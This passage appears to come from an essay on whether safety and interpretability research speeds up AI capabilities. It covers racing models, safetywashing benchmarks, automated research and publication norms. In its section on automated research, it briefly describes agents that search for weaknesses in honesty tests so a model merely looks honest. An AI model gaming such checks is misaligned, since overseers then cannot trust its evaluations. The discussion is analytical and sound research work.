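In a third model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), speed matters much more than the amount of safety research. Three companies race from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the companies all follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4%. If they keep racing but each must put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times as much as before, the chance falls only to 54%.

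The reason resembles Soares's point about sequential work. Half of the safety learning in the model comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. The rest has diminishing returns to computing power, so quadrupling the computing power spent on safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, and fitted the model so that the companies race at that speed. The results are therefore consequences of these assumptions, not estimates of the actual danger.

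### Are safety scores just capability scores?

All of these arguments depend on telling progress in safety apart from progress in capabilities. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of many language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could summarise most of the differences in a single capability score for each model i:

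capability(i) = w₁z₁(i) + w₂z₂(i) + …

Here z₁(i) is model i's standardised score on the first test, and the weights w are chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The resulting score accounted for roughly three-quarters of that variation. The team then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their capability ranking.

Scores on several popular benchmarks closely tracked general capability, with correlations of around 0.8 for tests of moral judgement and for a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore report great progress on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, which is the practice the title refers to. Other benchmarks had weak or negative correlations with capability. For example, bigger models had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so they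 did worse on a test that counts such knowledge as a danger.

How closely a property followed capability could also depend on how it was measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common calibration score also rewards being right more often and followed capability very closely, while a score that measures only the match between confidence and accuracy followed it only loosely.

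A high correlation shows that the property has tended to improve by itself as models get better, so special research on it adds less. It doesn't show that the property is unimportant, or that research on it speeds up capabilities. In the toy calculation, someone who measures alignment with such a benchmark will overestimate a, because some of the improvement would have come from c anyway. The correlation also describes only the models in the sample, and may not hold for later ones.

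Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to report these correlations and favour benchmarks that capability alone doesn't improve. Karvonen and colleagues have since made a similar check on interpretability. They separated what activation-reading tools contributed from what a capable model could work out without them, and found that the tools added nothing.

### When AI does the research

Olah's bet was about how people would design AI, but AI agents now do part of the research. Even when agents can finish many of the tasks people give them, research may speed up by a much smaller proportion.

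Suppose a researcher gives agents tasks that used to take half of the working week, and the agents finish half of that work without taking up anyone's time. The researcher then saves a quarter of the week and works about 1.3 times as fast. Having to check some of the results reduces this gain, but people also hand over tasks they would never have had time for, which increases it.

Human insight is less of a bottleneck for capabilities wherever agents can find an answer by trying many things. For example, AlphaEvolve found a probe design about as good as the one Google's researchers had worked out. If agents would soon have found an improvement anyway, a safety researcher who publishes it today brings it forward by weeks instead of years, so publishing it does less to speed up capabilities.

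However, adding researchers doesn't shorten the wait for expensive experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory that needs several rounds of changes and tests before it becomes more productive. Hiring more workers doesn't shorten those rounds, but an accurate simulator would, because people could try many changes at once without waiting for the real production line. A good theory of deep learning can do the same by letting developers predict the result of a large training run instead of waiting for it, which is much of what scaling laws are for. So general theory may speed up capabilities even more when a company has thousands of automated researchers waiting for results. It could also shorten some of the alignment work that Soares considers sequential, as long as the delay comes from waiting for experiments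 rather than ideas.

Agents can help with alignment too, for instance by labelling features or running audits. But capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a change worked, and alignment researchers often can't. An agent can try a thousand ways of lowering a model's loss and keep the best. If it tries a thousand ways of making a model look honest, it is searching for weaknesses in its test of honesty. Automated research therefore seems likely to raise c more than a, at least until there are better ways to check alignment work.

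It also undermines the hope that the fastest way to make progress will be one people can understand. Agents may well understand, in some sense, why a design works even if no person does. The limits of human understanding would then hinder supervision more than they would slow progress.

### Whether to publish

Whenever interpretability researchers finish a paper, they have to decide whether to publish it. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their guidance on this partly because of concern over H3, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. They start with a strong case for publishing. Alignment probably needs many people who build on one another's work, newcomers can't read privately circulated documents, and researchers check their results more carefully when outsiders will read them.

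They weigh this against how easily a finding advances alignment compared with capabilities. They consider a new circuit of a familiar kind very low risk. Detection methods such as probes also seem fairly safe, because they rarely suggest changes to an architecture. Fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk. For example, a breakthrough on superposition might make models much easier to read but also much cheaper to run.

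They recommend sharing risky work first with a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing low-risk work widely. The options in between are a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint, and a conference paper. A large share of the forum's readers care about safety, while a conference paper reaches many people whose job is to improve capabilities. Publication is hard to reverse, so they advise caution by default and a second opinion from someone more senior. They also warn against relying too much on past experience. A few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

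Hobbhahn and Chan also want to keep some evaluations in reserve, because developers can train against any test that is public.

The researchers they consulted disagreed widely. One thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making models more interpretable also make them less capable, which strengthens the case for publishing those methods. He added that if work is too risky to publish, it may be better not to do it. Nanda cared more about what the field rewards than about publication rules. He wanted researchers to win respect for discovering true things about models, and said he would be sad if the high-status achievement were making models better. Potts wants nearly the opposite. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls for methods with a clear path from analysis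 to improvement. Both want interpretability to be useful, but Potts's version would raise c much more directly.

Soares wanted a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance the leading models. He thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research, and he acknowledged that closing interpretability research to the public would slow that research down.

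Secrecy has worked in science. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, at Leo Szilard's urging, withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But that secret was a single measurement with an obvious use, and very few people had it. Dangerous results in interpretability are harder to identify, and several companies and universities may find the same one within months.

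A commenter on Soares's post thought he had underestimated the downside of keeping interpretability research closed because he treated it as a search for one great insight. If progress depends instead on good software tools, those tools will improve as cars and programming libraries did, through thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add features. A closed network of a few dozen people can't improve tools this way. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models and routinely did so.

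Another commenter worried that the researchers most concerned about safety would comply and stop sharing, while those who expect alignment to take care of itself would carry on and move fastest.

In Gan's model, if every company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its own research created. The companies would then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is partial and late, and it also reaches foreign competitors, so a few more open papers are unlikely to cause this slowdown. But the model does show that secrecy is part of what gives companies a reason to race.

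Keeping a finding private also doesn't stop a company from using it. An AI company has a strong commercial incentive to hide an insight from its rivals and build it into its own next model. Capabilities then advance anyway, and the public can't check the research. Soares's network avoids this only if its members keep their promise not to use what they learn. That would be hard for people who work at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which employ many of the best interpretability researchers and also train the leading models.

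Publishing most current work on audits and monitoring seems better than holding it back. The known capability gains from this work are small, and outsiders have caught important weaknesses in the tools. The case for holding back a finding is strongest when its most obvious use is to make a model cheaper or stronger, and others probably wouldn't discover it soon. But a company that holds back such a finding should also be willing to leave it out of its own models.
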